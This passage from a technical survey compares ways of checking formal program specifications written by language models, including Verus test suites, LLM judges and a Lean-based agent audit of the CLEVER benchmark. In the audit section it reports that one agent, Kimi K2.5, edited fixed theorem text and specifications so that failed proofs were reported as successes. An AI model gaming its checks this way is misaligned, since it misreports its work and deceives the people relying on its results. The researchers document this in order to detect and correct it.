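How much this matters depends on where the program comes from. Silva and colleagues reviewed ten randomly chosen VeriEquivBench specifications that the benchmark labels weak but DafnyCert certified as strong. All ten matched the task's description. The model that wrote those programs had a reference Python solution to follow, so it had less room to misread the task. In Dafny-Synthesis, where models had no reference solution, the only specification of this type determined a single behaviour, which was wrong.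 Eleven cases are few, and the ten successes are compatible with a mismatch rate of up to 26%. Still, the results fit the explanation that agreement with a program is good evidence about a specification when there is independent reason to trust the program, but poor evidence when one model wrote both from the same paragraph.

Zeng and colleagues' own remedy is to have one model, Grok 4, translate the specification back into English and another, Claude 4, compare the translation with the original task. In the tournament case, the translation makes the mistake visible because it describes counting the possible results of games in a fixed bracket, but the task was to count arrangements of players. However, the judge's verdict printed with this example is about a ski resort's revenues, so it does not show that the judge noticed the mistake.

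### Comparing the checks on the same files: VerusEval

A reference specification can expose a mistake that the program and its specification share, unless the reference contains it too. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used references to measure how much each of several less laborious checks misses. They ran four generation systems with five language models on 762 tasks, producing 13,716 Verus files, each meant to contain a program, a generated specification and a proof. Verus accepted 7,134 files, of which 7,081 contained the required function.

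Wang and colleagues put each accepted specification through three checks:

- **Vacuity:** Verus tries to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true.
- **Comparison with the reference:** Verus tries to prove that the two preconditions imply each other and that the two postconditions do.
- **Test cases:** Verus checks the specification on 4,716 correct outputs, 4,028 wrong outputs and 2,897 invalid inputs, spread over the tasks.

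A model and some fixed rules proposed the test cases, so they cover only a sample of possible behaviour, but Verus has to prove the verdict on each one. For a wrong output, it must prove that the postcondition is false, whereas Lahiri's tool required only a failed proof. An invalid input also counts as rejected if the program crashes on it.

The comparison is stricter than VERINA's because it doesn't assume the precondition when comparing postconditions. The two postconditions for the maximum of a list, one with a membership clause and one with a least upper bound, agree on every non-empty list but not on the empty one. They would fail this comparison even if both preconditions excluded the empty list. Wang and colleagues accepted this strictness so that a failure could be traced to one part of the specification.

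Of the 7,081 specifications, 2,995 (42.3%) passed all three checks and 3,790 (53.5%) failed at least one. The rest had an unfinished check. The 53.5% figure overstates how many specifications are faulty, since 2,083 specifications failed only because Verus did not find a proof that they matched the reference. About 1,700, or 24% of the 7,081 accepted files, failed a test case or were proved vacuous, which is firmer evidence of a fault.

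A higher verifier acceptance rate did not reliably mean better specifications. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus system had 77.0% of its files accepted, against 73.4% for its competitor StarVerus, but 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions were always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. AutoVerus was built to write proofs for specifications that people supply, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to write specifications as well.

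Test cases found many faults but left a good deal open. They rejected 1,672 of the accepted specifications. Of the 4,749 that passed every available case, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference. To find out what the tests were missing, the researchers took specifications with a proof of equivalence, changed each in a known direction, and ran the tests again:

| Change to the specification | Variants | Caught by the tests |
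|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes valid inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition admits invalid inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition weaker than the reference | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition stronger than the reference | 72 | 0 |

Some of the misses are easy to fix. In one task, a variant dropped the condition that N must be positive, but every invalid input in the tests also broke a condition on an array's length, so the variant still rejected them all. Each invalid input should break only one condition, as VERINA's wrong outputs for its array task each break one clause.

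The deeper reason for the zero in the last row is that no test contains a correct output different from the program's own, and only such an output could show that the postcondition is too strong. The researchers kept a variant only if Verus still accepted the program, so the program's own outputs always satisfy the stronger postcondition. The correct outputs in the tests come from running the reference program, which presumably gives the same results. LeetProof has the same gap, and more random inputs would not close it.

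The comparison with references does check this direction, and most of its failures occurred in it. In 1,599 of the 3,765 specifications that failed the comparison, Verus proved that the generated specification was at least as strong as the reference but could not prove the converse. Only 599 showed the opposite. When a generated specification is stronger than its reference, it may be too strong, but the reference may also be too weak. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for references for which several models had written specifications that were stronger in the same way, and for references that showed signs of vacuity. They selected 61 for review and judged 36 to be probably defective. Of those 36, 20 left out part of what the program guarantees.

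One of these was for the smallest entry of an array. The reference required the result to be no larger than any entry but did not require it to be one of them, so it accepted −100 for [3,1,2]. Eleven generated specifications from five models included the missing clause, and all eleven had failed the comparison. After the researchers added the clause to the reference, Verus proved ten of them equivalent to it. The eleventh still failed only because the comparison of postconditions does not assume that the array is non-empty.

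## Executable specifications against human-made tests: Verus-SpecGym

VerusEval took its test cases from reference programs and reference specifications, so a fault in a reference could carry over into the tests. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, May 2026) grades Verus specifications without a reference specification, using material from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. For each problem, this material includes official tests, a checker that decides whether an output is right, and inputs that contestants wrote to break one another's programs.

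Verus-SpecBench is a collection of 581 problems, and Verus-SpecGym is the environment in which an agent works on them. The agent receives the problem in English and a file with fixed input and output types, and must write the precondition and postcondition. It can run shell commands, read the Verus documentation, and call a command that checks its draft on three sample cases and returns Verus's error messages. The samples contain only valid inputs and correct outputs, so they cannot reveal that a draft also accepts invalid inputs or wrong outputs. The agent has 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The evaluator then runs the hidden tests, and the specification must pass all of them.

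### Turning a formula into a program

For each test case, the evaluator uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the case, and also to try to prove that it rejects it. If both attempts fail, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it on the case. Lahiri's Dafny tool had to treat a failed proof as a rejection, and Yang and colleagues needed a Rocq proof for every correct output. Running the specification avoids both problems. This matters most for postconditions, where the evaluator could often reach a verdict on the two best models' specifications only by running them.

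A Verus feature called exec_spec does the compiling. It turns a statement about every number in a range into a loop that stops at the first failure. Suppose a function should return the leftmost position of k in an array. One clause of its postcondition might require that k does not occur before the reported position:

```
for every i with 0 ≤ i < pos: arr[i] ≠ k     -- specification

ok := true                                    -- compiled program
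for i from 0 up to pos - 1:
    if arr[i] = k: ok := false, stop
```

The original feature handled only simple types and statements about one variable at a time. Agarwal and colleagues extended it to several variables and to sequences, sets, multisets and maps. Every variable still needs a lower and an upper limit, although the limits may depend on variables introduced earlier. A condition on every possible list cannot be compiled, so the longest-increasing-subsequence postcondition that VERINA could not test would not run here either. The researchers also left out problems with floating-point numbers, which Verus did not support.

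A model has to write specifications that run fast enough as well as have the right meaning, because some formulas compile but take too long to run. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1, and the numbers can be close to 10^18. If a specification requires that no number from 2 up to the smaller of the two divides both, the compiled loop may need about 10^18 steps. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor in fewer than a hundred steps, and exec_spec allows recursion, so it can compile this algorithm.

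Compiled arithmetic can also overflow, which stops the program with an error. Verus can generate a proof that rules out such errors, but this proof sometimes fails even when the compiled code would work on the test, so Agarwal and colleagues left it out. A case that ends in a timeout or an error has no verdict and does not count as passed, which can penalise a correct specification, as VERINA's unknown verdicts can. For at least 86% of the problems, some model wrote an executable specification that passed every test. The failures on the rest could be due to the models or to the limits of what exec_spec can run.

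### Four groups of tests

The tests fall into four groups, each suited to catching a different fault. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate them with the task of finding the leftmost position of k in an array. The array must be in ascending order and may contain repeats. Positions are numbered from 0, and the correct result is −1 if k is absent.

| Group | Test | Faulty specification | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
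| Valid inputs | [10,20,20,20,30], k = 20 | Requires each entry to exceed the one before | Precondition excludes a valid input |
| Invalid inputs | [3,2,3], k = 2 | Checks only the length of the array | Precondition admits an invalid input |
| Right outputs | [10,20,20,20,30], k = 24, result −1 | Requires the result to be a position of k | Postcondition is too strong |
| Wrong outputs | [10,20,20,20,30], k = 20, result 3 | Accepts any position of k | Postcondition is too weak |

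The official Codeforces tests consist of valid inputs with right outputs, so they can fill only two of the groups. The other two depend on hacks, which are inputs that contestants propose to break another contestant's program after it has passed the official tests. If the input violates the problem's rules, it becomes an invalid-input test. Otherwise it becomes a valid-input test, and the attacked program's output provides a second test. Codeforces' checker classifies that output as right or wrong.

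Unsuccessful hacks are also useful because they supply correct outputs that may differ from the official ones. In 92 of the 581 problems, an input can have more than one correct output. One such problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle and accepts the lengths in any order, so a postcondition that required ascending order would be too strong. An unsuccessful hack could reveal this, because another contestant's program may print the sticks in a different order. VerusEval's tests had no such alternative outputs.

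The researchers discarded invalid inputs that were merely malformed, such as the word "hello" in place of a number, because a parser would reject these before they reached the specification. They kept only problems with at least five tests in every group and capped each group at 200 tests. The average problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong ones.

An agent wrote the code that converts each problem's tests from text into Rust values. To guard against conversion errors, it also had to write code that converts the values back into text, and every test had to come back unchanged.

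### What hacks catch

The problem about common divisors shows why wrong outputs from real programs are useful. A program must split a range of integers into pairs whose members have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers in each pair not both be even. For the range 3 to 6, one hacked program paired 3 with 6 and 4 with 5, instead of 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. The postcondition accepted this output because each pair contains an odd number, even though 3 divides both 3 and 6.

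LeetProof's mutations, which make one small change to the right answer, would probably miss this fault. Changing one number either duplicates another or puts it out of range, and adding or deleting a pair gives the wrong number of pairs. The faulty postcondition rejects all of these. Swapping the two numbers within a pair gives another right answer. Only exchanging numbers between pairs exposes the fault, and a contestant's mistake happened to do this.

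To see how much the hacks add overall, compare the share of specifications that pass all valid inputs and right outputs with the share that pass all four groups:

| Model | Valid inputs and right outputs | All four groups | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 27 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 44 |
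| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 21 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 19 |

The last column follows from the published percentages. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failed specifications, 109 accepted every valid input and correct output, so the official tests would have missed them. The true number is probably higher, because some of the valid inputs and correct outputs also come from hacks.

Hacks have their own bias, because their wrong outputs come from programs that people wrote to win. If a specification accepts a wrong output that no contestant's program printed, the tests will miss the fault. Contestants' programs do sometimes print absurd answers, such as the four zeros and four copies of −1 among the hacks for the rectangle problem. But this happens by accident, so it makes sense to add systematic mutations as well.

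### How well the models did

The scores in the table date from May 2026 and probably understate what newer models can do. The three open-weight models scored lower than the three frontier models partly because of syntax. Many of the open-weight models' specifications did not compile, so their low scores do not measure how often they misunderstood the tasks. The limits on time and money also affect the scores, because a slow or expensive model gets fewer attempts to repair its draft.

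Scores fell as the problems got harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the easiest group and 50% on the hardest, which contains few problems. It failed on 10% of the easiest problems, which shows that even a simple program can be hard to specify.

Success on individual problems also varied between attempts, even though the overall score was stable. Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on the whole benchmark, and it scored 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%. But it solved only 202 problems (34.8%) in all three runs, and 439 (75.6%) in at least one. A user with no hidden tests would not know which attempt to trust, but if two attempts gave different results on the same input, the user would know that at least one was wrong.

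The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex could write programs for the problems it had failed to specify. They could test this on 187 problems where each input has one right output. The model solved 153 of them (82%) in Python, so it evidently understood most of these tasks well enough to program them. But the comparison is a little unfair to specification writing, because a program only has to give right outputs on valid inputs, while a specification must also identify invalid inputs and reject wrong outputs.

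### Three kinds of failure

Agarwal and colleagues found three recurring faults. One is a precondition that leaves out something the problem guarantees. In one task, the program is given n rectangles and must find a point that lies in at least n − 1 of them. The problem guarantees that such a point exists. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the coordinates of each rectangle but omitted this guarantee, so a hack with three rectangles, no two of which share a point, satisfied their preconditions. If the postcondition is correct, no program could be verified against such a specification, because this input has no right answer.

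Another is a postcondition that is too weak. The goal in the rectangle problem is to choose the four sticks that minimise P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function for comparing these ratios but never used it in the postcondition, which therefore accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form. On one hack it accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a ratio of about 17.1, although the list contained enough sticks of length 1 for a square with a ratio of 16.

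The third is a postcondition that is too strong. One problem asks how many points with integer coordinates lie in at least one of several circles centred on the x-axis. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specification divided the circles into horizontal intervals, sorted and merged them, and added up the lengths. This procedure contained a mistake, and the specification rejected the right answer, 13, for a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and one of radius 1 centred at 1. The smaller circle adds no new points, so the answer is the count for the larger one. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test with a simpler method that counts the points at each x-coordinate once.

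Both specifications are algorithms, perhaps partly because they had to be executable. The plain definition, which counts every pair (x, y) contained in some circle, is much easier to check by eye. But the centres can lie anywhere from −10^9 to 10^9, so a loop over all the coordinates would take far too long.

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in Lean by giving each specification two postconditions. One is a plain definition and the other is executable, and a proof shows that they agree on every valid input. Tests run only the executable version. For 35.5% of the 3,037 LeetCode problems in the dataset, Lean could derive the executable version from the definition automatically. The proof attempts uncovered errors in 31 problems that had passed both the tests and LLM judges, and 19 of these errors were in the definition, which no test had run. The definition is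 readable and the tests take little compute, but each specification needs an equivalence proof.

### When more tests stop helping

Agarwal and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been with fewer tests. Suppose a group has T tests, of which a faulty specification passes P. If an evaluator picks k of the T tests at random, the chance that at least one exposes the fault is

1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k),

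where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 80 tests, of which 8 expose the fault, a random 25 catch it about 96% of the time. If only one test exposes it, 25 catch it about 31% of the time.

With no tests, every specification passes. The calculated scores drop steeply over the first few tests, then level off after about 25 to 50 per group. Scores for right outputs take the longest to level off, and for some models adding tests kept helping until about 50 to 75.

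This is good evidence that many of the tests are redundant. It can't show how many faults the whole suite misses, because the calculation counts a specification as faulty only if some test in the suite rejects it. A new kind of test could lower the scores again, as Bai and colleagues' additions did on VERINA.

### A prompted judge compared with the tests

The hidden tests also made it possible to measure an LLM judge's errors. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge the specifications it had written. For each one, the judge saw the English problem, a few official test cases and the specification, and had to decide whether the specification was correct. The researchers left out 54 specifications that did not compile. Of the remaining 527, 336 passed the hidden tests and 191 failed.

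| | Tests accept | Tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 310 | 49 |
| Judge fails | 26 | 142 |

The judge passed 49 of the 191 specifications that the tests had rejected, a false acceptance rate of 26%. It failed 26 of the 336 that the tests had accepted, a false rejection rate of 8%. It agreed with the tests on 452 of the 527 specifications, or 86%, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 64%.

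The judge's verdicts are still informative. The tests found faults in 36% of all the specifications, but in only 14% of those the judge passed. How reliable a verdict is depends on how common faults are. If only 10% of specifications were faulty and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 3% of those it passed would be faulty, but nearly half of those it failed would be good. A developer who acted on its verdicts would then spend much of the time repairing specifications that needed no repair.

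These error rates come from one model in one set-up. The judge had written the specifications, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. It also had a few official tests to work from, none of which included a wrong output or an invalid input. A judge that could run tools, like the agents in the audit of CLEVER, might have found some of the counterexamples this one missed.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 362 pairs of English descriptions and Dafny contracts, about half of them with a planted fault. Asked for a yes or no, the model rejected 20% of the faithful contracts and missed about 12% of the faulty pairs overall. It missed about a quarter of the pairs with the fault planted in the English description. Sonnet was more inclined to reject than GPT-5.3-Codex, although the two models' tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

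According to Amster and colleagues, the direct question is weak because a judge that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. To avoid this, they use back-translation, as Zeng and colleagues did, and hide the description from the model that translates. On the Dafny pairs, this raised the judge's accuracy, averaged equally over faithful and faulty pairs, from 84.0% to 93.1%. Part of the gain came from hints about harmless rewording and common faults, since adding only these hints to the direct question raised accuracy to 88.9%. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had less to gain because it already scored between 91.4% and 94.8% with the direct question across four formal languages.

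A judge's scores also depend on what it can compare the specification with. In VerusEval, Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to score specifications from 0 to 1. Those that Verus had accepted averaged 0.93 when the model had to infer the intended behaviour from the program, but 0.78 when it could see the reference specification. A judge that sees only the program can easily miss a mistake that the program and specification share.

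The Codeforces tests are also an imperfect standard for judges because they can miss faults. Some of the 26 specifications that the judge rejected and the tests accepted may be wrong. If all 26 were wrong, the judge would have made no false rejections, and its false acceptance rate would be 23%.

Some of the 310 specifications that both accepted may also be faulty. AuXSpec offers a rough estimate of how many. After its problems had passed tests and LLM judges, experts reviewed 300 of them and found errors in 21, and a correctness proof revealed one more. Those errors could be in the program or the specification, and the tests and judges differed from those in Verus-SpecGym. But if the same 7% of the 310 were faulty, the judge would have accepted about 23 more faulty specifications, and its false acceptance rate would rise from 26% to about 34%.

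## Agents as judges: the audit of CLEVER

GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own Verus specifications by reading them. Sosso and colleagues used agents with access to Lean as judges, and each agent had to try to prove two specifications equivalent before reporting what was wrong with either. Their audit found faults in half of CLEVER's reference specifications, and because the judges were agents, it also tests agentic judging.

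### Provers that explain their failures

The method grew out of an earlier experiment by the same researchers. They gave several provers a reference program and its specification, without the English description, and asked them to prove that the program satisfied the specification. The provers found 17 faulty entries among 49 from CLEVER, and 6 in VERINA. They found these faults without being asked to look for any, because some of the theorems were false. Aristotle tries to prove the negation of a claim as well as the claim itself, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, explained why a proof could not work. When also given the English descriptions, Claude Code proposed repairs for all 23 entries.

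For the full audit, Sosso and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Each ran in different agent software, but all three had the same prompts and the same Lean tools, which display error messages and unfinished goals and search Lean's mathematical library. An agent first wrote a specification from the English. A fresh agent running the same model then received both specifications and the equivalence theorem. It had one attempt, which had to end in one of four verdicts:

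- **Proved:** Lean accepts the equivalence proof.
- **Second reading:** the specifications differ, but both are valid interpretations of the English.
- **Fault:** at least one specification contradicts the English or the test cases. The agent also has to say whether the reference, the generated specification or both are wrong.
- **Failure:** the agent has no proof and no explanation.

"Second reading" and "fault" both required a rigorous argument or a counterexample.

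An agent may misreport its own work. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the Lean file that it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or rewriting a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. The researchers added a check that restores the fixed text and sends the agent back to work with a description of its mistake. After three unsuccessful corrections, the attempt counts as a failure. Claude's reports agreed with CLEVER's own evaluator in all but two cases, and neither was a false claim of success.

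### What a stuck proof reveals

Problem 24, the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n, shows how a proof attempt can expose a fault. Suppose the agent's own specification requires, for every n above 1, that the result r be a positive divisor of n, smaller than n, and at least as large as any other such divisor. To prove that the reference implies this, the agent has to show that r is positive, among other things. Lean then displays roughly the following:

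```
given:  1 < n
given:  0 < r → r ∣ n → (∀ x, x ∣ n → x ≠ n → x ≤ r)
prove:  0 < r
```

The agent is trying to prove 0 < r, but the only information about r is conditional on 0 < r, so the agent can't use it. The obvious value to try is r = 0. Lean can confirm that, for n = 6, the reference accepts 0 and the agent's specification rejects it. The reference is wrong according to the English description, because 0 does not divide 6.

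Someone who only reads the reference sees "positive", "divides n" and "largest" in a sensible order and could easily overlook that the arrows make the first two conditions rather than requirements. Attempting the proof makes this mistake hard to repeat, because Lean rejects any step that relies on a requirement the formula doesn't state.

A stuck proof does not show that two specifications differ, because the prover may be too weak. Requiring a counterexample separates the two cases. In Claude's first run, with a minimal prompt, only 4 of the 161 equivalence attempts ended in failure. Claude judged the reference specification to be at fault in 67 problems and reported that 22 could be read in a second way. For those 22, the researchers also checked whether one specification implied the other. Claude's was strictly stronger in 15 cases, partly because the references tend to leave the output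 unrestricted on invalid inputs, and strictly weaker in one.

Lean can check only one part of each verdict, the claim that two specifications differ. The other part is a judgement about the English, and most disagreements between agents were about that judgement.

### Agreement between runs and between models

Each agent went through the benchmark at least twice, once with the minimal prompt and once with guidelines and example cases. To compare the runs, Sosso and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

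κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Here a is the share of problems on which the runs agree, and c is the share on which they would agree if each run assigned its flags at random. On 87% of the problems, Claude's runs agreed on whether the reference was faulty. They would agree on 51% by chance, so κ = 0.73.

| Agent | Reference blamed in both runs | In one run | In neither | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 21 | 82 | 0.73 |
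| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 15 | 81 | 0.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28 | 28 | 105 | 0.55 |

Of the problems where Kimi judged the reference to be at fault in either run, it did so in both runs for only half, so a single run of Kimi is not very reliable. But these figures probably understate how consistent the judges are. In the second run, the agents wrote new specifications and could consult test cases, so a changed verdict can reflect new evidence. Giving a judge the same pair of specifications twice would measure consistency more directly.

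The models also agreed with one another on whether a reference was faulty. Agreement was highest between Claude and GPT-5.4 (κ = 0.81), followed by Claude and Kimi (κ = 0.75) and GPT-5.4 and Kimi (κ = 0.72).

The researchers then measured GPT-5.4 and Kimi against the audit's final list of 81 flawed entries, which contains the 80 flawed references and problem 160, whose fault is in a helper function. An agent got credit for an entry if it reported that the reference was at fault, either in one of the two equivalence runs or in a later attempt to prove a program correct against that reference.

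| Agent | Flagged among the 81 flawed entries | Flagged among the 80 others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76 (94%) | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62 (77%) | 1 |
| Either of them | 77 (95%) | 8 |

By this standard, GPT-5.4 missed 6% of the flawed references and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The reading judge on Codeforces problems had a false acceptance rate of 26% and a false rejection rate of 8%. The tasks differ too much for this gap to show how much attempting a proof helps. The agents had three chances to flag each reference. They were also checking for human mistakes, which are often slips in Lean, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex was checking for its own.

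GPT-5.4 missed five flawed entries, and adding Kimi caught only one of them. Kimi missed only 23% of flawed entries overall, so if the two agents' misses were independent, it would have missed about one of those five instead of four. A second agent with the same prompts and tools is therefore a weaker safeguard than its own detection rate suggests.

### Could the models have memorised the benchmark?

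CLEVER has been public since February 2025, so all three models may have seen it in training. Sosso and colleagues point out that such exposure should have made the audit find fewer faults, because a model that remembered the references would reproduce them, mistakes included, and the equivalence proofs would succeed. The models also could not have memorised equivalence proofs from the benchmark, which has never included them.

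They also ran GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, on 16 randomly chosen problems. It flagged the reference specification as wrong in 7 of the 9 problems where the reference was flawed, and in none of the other 7. The sample is small, but the result fits the larger runs. GPT-5.1 was a much weaker prover than GPT-5.4, completing 31 of 80 proof attempts compared with 52. A judge seems able to be good at finding where two specifications differ even if it can't always prove equivalence when they agree.

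### Bugs and second readings

The strongest outside support for the list comes from CLEVER's developers. The auditors sent them the findings about the benchmark, each with its argument or counterexample, and the developers accepted all of them. This is good evidence that the flagged references are wrong, but little evidence about the references that nobody flagged.

Of GPT-5.4's eight extra flags, five are for problems where the audit found two valid readings (0, 29, 30, 57 and 87). The other three are for problems where Claude had written a specification and proved it equivalent to the reference (25, 96 and 118). The task in problem 57 is to decide whether a list is monotonic. The specifications differ on lists with equal neighbours, such as [1,2,2], which only some people would call increasing. This is the only one of the eight references that Kimi also called faulty.

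GPT-5.4 later proved a program correct against each of the eight references, which Sosso and colleagues take as a sign that it had wrongly flagged them as flawed. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5.4 also proved programs correct against 33 of the flawed entries.

Kimi erred in the other direction. It missed 19 of the 81 flawed entries, but for 18 of those it had reported a second reading at least once. It therefore found a difference in all but one of the flawed entries, but often treated it as an unusual interpretation rather than a bug. The models differ most on this distinction. All three agents gave the verdict of second reading for only 8 of the 13 problems that the audit classed that way. When all five outcomes (proved, second reading, faulty reference, faulty generated specification and failure) are counted separately, κ between models falls to between 0.39 and 0.61.

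Whether the reference is faulty or the description is ambiguous may not matter much at first to someone repairing a benchmark. Either way, a person has to decide what the task means, and the counterexample shows where that decision is needed. The distinction matters a good deal for scoring, because if a judge excuses every odd specification as a second reading of the description, a model that misunderstands the task gets full marks.

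### Programs proved correct against wrong references

The agents also wrote a program for each problem and tried to prove that it satisfied the reference specification. This exposes a fault if the specification is impossible to satisfy or rejects the program that the English description calls for. No agent used this method to flag a reference outside the list of 81, but the method exposed only about half of that list: 44 for Claude, 41 for GPT-5.4 and 39 for Kimi.

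This happens because the agent sees the specification before it writes the program. It can write a program to suit an odd specification, and the ordinary program already satisfies one that is too weak. Claude completed a proof against 13 of the 17 flawed entries whose type of fault usually weakens a specification, such as a missing requirement, but against only 21 of the other 64. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, with 13 of 17 and 20 of 64. The researchers inferred from the type of fault whether it weakened the specification, without checking each entry, so these proportions are approximate.

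Still, 4 of GPT-5.4's 76 detections and 7 of Kimi's 62 came from program proofs, after the equivalence attempts had missed them. Program proofs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the specification. Claude found seven faults in its own programs, on five problems. Three of these programs stopped after a fixed number of steps, which was too few for some inputs. A failed program proof, like a failed equivalence proof, therefore has to be investigated to find out what is at fault.

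### Claude's verdicts as the yardstick

The list of 81 flawed entries is based on the verdicts from Claude's runs. Sosso and colleagues reviewed those verdicts by hand, settled the cases where runs disagreed and added faults that Claude had missed. The list therefore cannot be used to measure Claude's detection rate. If both Claude and the reviewers missed a fault in a reference, that reference would count as sound, and a correct report of the fault by GPT-5.4 would count as a false alarm.

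Claude's verdicts were at least stable. It blamed the reference for 73 of the 81 flawed entries in at least two of its three equivalence runs, and for 51 in all three. But it could still have made the same mistake in every run.

An equivalence proof doesn't rule out a flawed entry either, since two specifications can be wrong in the same way. Seven runs produced accepted proofs against flawed entries. Besides the repeated faults and vacuous proofs described earlier, these included two runs on problem 160, where Claude and Kimi each wrote a specification that called the same faulty helper function as the reference. Lean compared each pair of specifications correctly, but the mistake was in a definition they shared.

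There is less evidence about the specifications that the agents wrote. For 79 problems, Claude's specification counts as valid although the reference was flawed and no equivalence proof exists. One convincing counterexample against the reference is enough to explain why the proof failed, but it doesn't show that the generated specification is right. Once the judging agent has found a fault in the reference, it may also have less reason to keep looking for faults in the generated specification. Hand review supports these specifications, but nobody outside the audit has confirmed them, whereas CLEVER's developers confirmed the faults in the references.

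Claude's later attempts to prove programs correct against its own specifications show that this concern is justified. They revealed six semantic errors in the specifications from the minimal prompt and one in those from the guided prompt. Some of the faulty specifications had passed the equivalence stage.

The researchers left the flawed references unrepaired. A fairly simple experiment would be to correct them and rerun the equivalence proofs. A match would support Claude's specification, while a mismatch would reveal either a remaining fault or a different reading of the problem. VerusEval did this with its reference for finding the smallest element of an array, and ten of eleven generated specifications then matched.

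### Time and money

Of the three, only Claude has recorded costs. The median cost was $0.25 for writing a specification or program and $1.17 for attempting a proof. A few very long attempts raised the mean for proofs to $2.26, and those that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11 each. At these rates, one pass over CLEVER, with a specification and an equivalence attempt for each of the 161 problems, costs roughly $400. The people who wrote the references spent about 40 minutes on each, including review.

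| Agent | Median time per proof attempt | Time limit | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.7 minutes | 1 hour | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 minutes | 1 hour | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 minutes | 4 hours | 9.6% |

Kimi took longer partly because it ran on a local computing cluster and partly because it needed more steps. Its successful attempts used about as many tokens (words or fragments of words) as the other agents' did, but its failed ones used 17 to 20 million each. Every agent used the most tokens on its failed attempts, which left it with nothing to report.

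About a fifth of the time Claude and GPT-5.4 spent on proofs went to running Lean and searching its library. Most of the rest went to the models' computation.

### The same references under random tests

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026), the LeetProof paper, lists the 18 CLEVER entries in which its random tests found a problem. The audit also lists its findings by number, so readers can compare the methods entry by entry.

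The comparison only works if both lists number the problems the same way. Thakur and colleagues kept HumanEval's numbers, which run from 0 to 163, and the descriptions of the faults confirm that the numbering matches. In both lists, for example, problem 9 is not among the faulty specifications, and problem 94 has a specification that is incorrect rather than merely weak. According to the audit, that specification selects the smallest prime in a list when the task is to find the largest.

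| Entries flagged by random tests | Audit's verdict on the reference specification |
|---|---|
| 7, 24, 27, 44, 49, 68, 69, 79, 84, 88, 89, 94, 156, 161 | Faulty |
| 29, 30 | Valid, but a second reading exists |
| 96 | No fault found |
| 9 | No fault found (the reference program is wrong) |

Without problem 9, the overlap is 14 out of 17. That is better than chance, but by less than it may seem, because half of all the references are faulty and a random choice of 17 would include eight or nine of them. The two lists also sometimes give different faults for the same reference. Feng and colleagues class the references for problems 44, 49 and 89 as too weak. According to the audit, the first two are impossible to satisfy on an invalid input, and the last decrypts when it should encrypt. Both descriptions may be right, since a reference can have more than one fault, but these three entries don't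 clearly show one method confirming the other.

The tests found 14 of the 80 flawed references, or 18%. This understates what they can do, because they covered only the 104 of 161 specifications in which LeetProof's developers could separate the precondition from the postcondition. If the flawed references were spread evenly, about 52 were among those 104, and the tests caught 27% of them. The tests caught at most 61%, or 14 of 23, which would be the rate if all 57 untested references were flawed.

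One likely reason for the misses is that the tests used the inputs in the benchmark's own test cases, which may well leave out the inputs that expose many of the faults. The reference for problem 100, for instance, is wrong only when n is negative. LeetProof tries many outputs for each test input but doesn't search for such inputs, whereas an agent often sees one when it gets stuck on a proof.

GPT-5.4 or Kimi had also flagged all 14 flawed references that the tests found, so the tests added none to the agents' findings, even without counting Claude's. The tests also missed the four faults that both GPT-5.4 and Kimi missed, in problems 20, 97, 103 and 104. A single input can expose each fault: a list with a repeated number for problem 20, a negative factor for 97, an average that should round up for 103, and the number 0 for 104. Either the references could not be separated for testing or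 the test cases lacked the right input. Better inputs would probably find more of these faults than further random outputs would.

### Where both methods raise the same doubt

The tests flagged three specifications that the audit did not fault: 29, 30 and 96. All three are among GPT-5.4's eight disputed entries. Three entries picked at random from the 80 unfaulted ones would all be among those eight only about once in 1,500 times, so GPT-5.4's disputed flags are not just noise. The agent and the tests both seem to have flagged these reference specifications because they accept outputs other than the expected one.

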